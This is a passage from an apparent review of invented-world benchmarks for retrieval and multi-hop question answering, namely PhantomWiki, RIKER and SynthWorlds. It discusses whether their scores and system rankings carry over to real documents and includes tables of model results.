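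In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to search a world of 1,000 people, rewarding them for correct answers. The models then did about as well in a new world of the same size, and slightly worse in one of 10,000 people. They can't have relied on memorised facts, because the new world had different people. But the result also means that a developer can train a model for PhantomWiki without seeing the test, because every world has the same kinds of sentences and relations.

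### An invented property business

Roig's RIKER benchmark applies a similar idea to business documents. Its program fills a database with people, companies, properties and the relationships between them. It then generates commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations from the database, using templates that vary in tone, order and optional clauses.

The program uses the same lists of names for all three types of document, so an agent who closes a lease can also write the field report about it and appear in a staff evaluation. If the program generated each document separately, one department might have a different manager in every file, and a question about which manager wrote the most evaluations would make no sense.

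About half of the questions can be answered from one document, such as a question about the monthly rent in a particular lease. Another 40% require combining several documents, for example to count a landlord's leases or add up the rents. The rest ask about things the documents don't contain, so the correct response is that the information isn't there.

Roig tested 33 models on a corpus of 32,000 tokens and fewer models on the larger corpora, with eight runs for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models included in all three tests.

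| Model | One document, 32K | One document, 128K | One document, 200K | Several documents, 32K | Several documents, 128K | Several documents, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.4 | 94.0 | 88.8 | 92.6 | 80.8 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.2 | 92.3 | 83.5 | 95.5 | 75.5 | 55.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 61.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.6 | 83.4 | 75.5 | 87.5 | 51.9 | 46.9 |
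| GLM-4.6 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 47.3 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 19.6 |

At 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, every model did worse on questions that combine documents than on questions about a single document. At 32,000 tokens, nine of the 33 models did better on the questions that combine documents, so Roig's conclusion that combining documents is consistently harder does not hold at that length. As in PhantomWiki, a larger corpus also changes the task. The smallest corpus has 10 leases and the largest has 60, so a question about all the leases requires six times as many facts in the largest.

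RIKER tests multi-hop reasoning less than its labels suggest. Its example of a "multi-hop" question asks when a landlord's most recent lease ends. Every relevant lease names the landlord, so a system can find them all with one search and pick the latest date, without using one lease to find another. Roig also put the whole corpus in the prompt in every test, so the published scores don't compare retrieval systems, although the benchmark could be used to do so.

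The questions about missing information benefit more from an invented world, because its designer can be certain that no answer exists. In a larger test of these questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 95.1% of the answerable questions right but invented answers to 17.3% of the unanswerable ones. GLM-4.5 was only slightly better on the answerable questions, at 96.7%, but invented answers to 2.1% of the unanswerable ones.

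Roig also generated three more corpora of about 128,000 tokens and retested four models. The top two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5, stayed within two points of each other and swapped places from one corpus to another. Qwen3-Coder-480B was always third and Granite-4-Small always a distant fourth. This is good evidence that rankings hold across invented corpora with the same design, but it can't show whether they hold on real ones.

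### What templates leave out

Real documents are often ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. A doctor's note might say that a patient stopped taking some tablets after a rash, leaving the reader to infer an allergy, while an older record still lists the drug as safe. A PhantomWiki-style article would state the allergy directly. Family relationships also have exact definitions, whereas medical and legal rules have many exceptions. A system could therefore follow a chain of ten family relationships correctly and still misread a treatment guideline.

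Template prose could also inflate the scores of graph-based RAG systems. "The hobby of David is birdwatching" is almost a triple already, so a system should have little trouble extracting one from it. Extraction was one of the main limits on graph-based systems in Nishida and colleagues' tests, and a benchmark made of such sentences would hide that limit.

Gong and colleagues chose this simplicity because Llama-3.3-70B made factual errors when they tried having it write the articles, which would have made the answer key unreliable. Using a model to write test material can also bias the results. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that search systems scored higher on machine-written queries than on real ones, and that tests favoured systems built on the model that had written them.

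Roig acknowledges that the documents lack scanning errors, jargon and contradictions, but says designers can add these to the generator. He calls success on RIKER necessary but not sufficient, since a system that can't find facts in invented documents will fail on real ones. "Necessary" is too strong for documents about famous people or places, where what a model remembers from training can make up for a poor search. The claim is more plausible for a company's private leases, which no model should have seen.

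Invented worlds can also contain shortcuts. In one version of their training world, Kabra and colleagues added details to the questions, such as a friend's hobby. A rare detail often led straight to the right article, so the models learned to search for the whole question. Given a MuSiQue question about the song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", one of these models searched for the whole question, then for slight rewordings, and gave the wrong song. A model trained on chains without the added details first worked out that the performer was Julian Lennon, then found "Hey Jude". The word-matching shortcut that Jiang and Bansal found in HotpotQA therefore doesn't depend on Wikipedia.

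### The same facts under different names

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) try to balance realism and control. They criticise template sentences as too simple, and argue that a low score on an invented world could mean that a model lacks either the reasoning ability or the background knowledge it normally uses.

Their solution is to write the same corpus twice. They take a connected set of facts from Wikidata and have a language model write articles from them, once with real names and once with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Each version has about 1.5 million tokens and the same 1,200 multi-hop questions. The difference between the two scores is the knowledge advantage:

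$$\text{KA} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{invented}}$$

Without documents, the six models scored about 20 F1 with real names and almost zero with invented ones. A single search raised both scores but didn't narrow the gap, which grew by 4 points for GPT-5-mini. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5 points for GPT-5-mini and by 10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

When Gu and colleagues supplied the right articles along with some distractors, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. But the retriever, HippoRAG 2, consistently found less of the evidence in the invented version. This suggests that unfamiliar names make the search harder, not the reasoning. Tests on Wikipedia may therefore overstate how well such a system would work on private documents.

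### Do the rankings match?

Researchers usually run a benchmark to choose between systems, so an invented world can be useful even if its scores are too high or too low, as long as it ranks the systems correctly.

Some of the best evidence comes from running the same agents on both versions of SynthWorlds. Kabra and colleagues compared agents trained in PhantomWiki's invented world with agents trained on real questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The table gives F1 scores from one training run per trained agent.

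| Agent | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no extra training | 17.7 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on an invented world | 35.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on real questions | 37.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on an invented world | 40.3 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on real questions | 43.2 | 33.8 |

The agents trained on real questions lead by 2 or 3 points when the names are real, which could be chance, but trail by 8 to 10 points when the names are invented. The facts and questions are the same, so changing the names alone is enough to change which agents score higher. Which ranking is more useful depends on what the system is for. Someone choosing an agent to search a company's files should probably trust the results with invented names more, because the agent won't recognise the names in those files either.

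The order is much more stable among agents with similar training. Kabra and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, bringing the total to four models, each with and without training in the invented world. Switching from real to invented names swaps only two of these eight agents, which score less than half a point apart on both versions.

Training in an invented world also raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on Wikipedia questions, from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA and from 24.5 to 44.7 on MuSiQue. Following chains of friends and relatives seems to build a skill that is also useful for Wikipedia questions, though some of the improvement may come from learning to use the search tool properly. Training on real questions instead led to higher scores, 74.1 on HotpotQA and 51.6 on MuSiQue.

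But a higher score on an invented test doesn't always mean a higher score on a real one. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on generated arithmetic problems, either by having it copy worked solutions or by rewarding it only for correct answers. Copying led to a higher score on new problems of the same kind (77%, compared with 65% for rewards) but a lower score on HotpotQA (40.0 F1, compared with 47.9). Copying had apparently taught the model more about the arithmetic problems and less about combining facts.

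Rankings can also change when only the questions are artificial. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, had GPT-4o write questions about four real collections of documents, two from Wikipedia and two from a software company. They then compared the rankings from these questions with the rankings from human-written ones, using Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

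For four systems that differed only in how they retrieved text, τ averaged between 0.67 and 0.84 on the standard measures of answer quality. Reversing one of the six possible pairs of systems would give a τ of 0.67. For systems that used different language models to write the answers, agreement was poor and sometimes negative. The machine-written questions were also easier, and one retrieved chunk was often enough to answer them, which would be a serious flaw in a multi-hop test.

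None of these studies compares system rankings on PhantomWiki or RIKER with rankings on medical or legal documents. This would be easier to check for RIKER, because companies have real leases. Researchers could test the same retrieval systems on invented and real leases, using the same types of question, and see whether the same systems score highest on both.
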